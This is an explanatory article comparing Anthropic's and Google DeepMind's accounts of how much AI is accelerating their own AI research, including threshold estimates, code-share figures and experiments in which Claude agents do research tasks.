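Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in question posed low catastrophic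 risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

If figures from 1.3 to 3 are all believable, no measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and a developer can sincerely report being on either side of the threshold. Developers also have incentives to report either result, because crossing the threshold brings burdensome obligations, while investors may welcome faster progress. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing for its stock-market listing that it has now crossed the threshold.

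### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research process as a whole, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. The report also tracks an internal index of 92 tests, which rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026, and by 0.118 after. The difference was not statistically significant.

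| Quantity | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% of merged code | More than 75% of production code |
| Output per engineer | 8 times as much code as in 2024; staff estimated 4 times the output in March | – |
| Research progress per year | About twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, in METR's judgment | About 1.3 times the earlier pace, which could be chance |
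| Part caused by AI | About 80% of the acceleration, in METR's judgment | "A major factor", according to its chief |

The two companies are closer together than their conclusions suggest. Google DeepMind's data are compatible with no acceleration but don't rule one out, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 at Anthropic. The companies' similar shares of AI-written code don't show how fast either is progressing. At Google DeepMind, about 88 percent of code changes still needed human editing in September, although the share that staff delegated entirely to agents had risen from 7.5 to 11.9 percent since April. Argon scored above the earlier trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

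On November 29, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) attributes the statement to an interview with the Financial Times. The interview did not quantify the effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026).

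Both accounts could be true. AI may have started to help more after the October report, and Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18. AI could also be a major factor in progress without accelerating it, if discoveries are getting harder and AI keeps the pace from falling. But the October report gives numbers that readers can examine, while Kavukcuoglu's remark shows only that the lab's chief believes AI caused a substantial part of its progress.

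### Research by AI agents

Most of this evidence concerns AI as an assistant, but Anthropic also reports that Claude is doing more research without step-by-step direction. Rodriguez cites company figures showing that the share of Anthropic's research work Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August.

Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Because every model starts from the same code, the test resembles a same-start comparison and is good evidence that later models are better at this kind of improvement.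 Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement and does not carry over to training real models.

Anthropic's test of research judgment can show that newer Claude models choose next steps better than older ones, but not that they choose better than researchers. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive direction and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for an earlier model. The selection favored the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

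In its most ambitious experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap between them that it recovered. For example, if the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would have recovered half of the gap.

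Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, while humans chose the problem and the scoring rubric. The agents spent about ten times as many hours as the two researchers, assuming each researcher worked 40 hours.

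The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because the agents had many chances to adapt their method to their particular setup. The experiment shows that agents can make fast progress on a research problem with a clear score, but it doesn't measure any of the four quantities. A method that agents discover adds to Anthropic's research progress only to the extent that it works on the models the company builds.
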